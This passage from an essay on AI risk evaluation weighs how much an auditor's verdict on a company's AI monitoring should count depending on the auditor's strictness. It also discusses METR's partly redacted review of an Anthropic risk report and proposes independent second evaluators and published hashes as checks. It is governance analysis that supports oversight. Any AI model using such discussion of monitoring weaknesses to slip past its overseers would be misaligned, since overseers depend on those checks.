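The effect of an auditor's friendliness also depends on the verdict. Suppose that half of all companies have weak monitoring. A strict auditor criticises 80 percent of the weak systems and 10 percent of the sound ones, while a friendly auditor criticises only 40 percent and 2 percent. The chance that a company's monitoring is weak would then be:

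| Auditor | After criticism | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 89% | 18% |
| Friendly | 95% | 38% |

If METR is as close to Anthropic as Gyges believes, its doubts about the monitoring deserve more weight, and its agreement that the overall risk was low deserves less.

### What the public can check

Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks outsiders should not also have to trust their judgment on difficult scientific questions. If evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful investigation from a careless one, and a company can choose a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Even in the investigation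 that Cotra describes as close to this ideal, the investigators did not publish their prompts or code.

By that standard, the November assessment falls short. Brinsa reports that METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary.

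A second delegate could provide a check without making the evidence public. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. If two organisations examined the same records and committed to their findings before comparing them, agreement would be stronger evidence than one verdict, unless both had relied on the same misleading summary from the company. The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is hardly independent, since the report is about Claude models.

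The company could also publish a hash of the unredacted report at the time of the review. Commercial secrets often lose their value within a few years, so the company could later release the full text. Readers could then use the hash to confirm that METR had seen the same version, and judge whether METR had described the missing evidence fairly.
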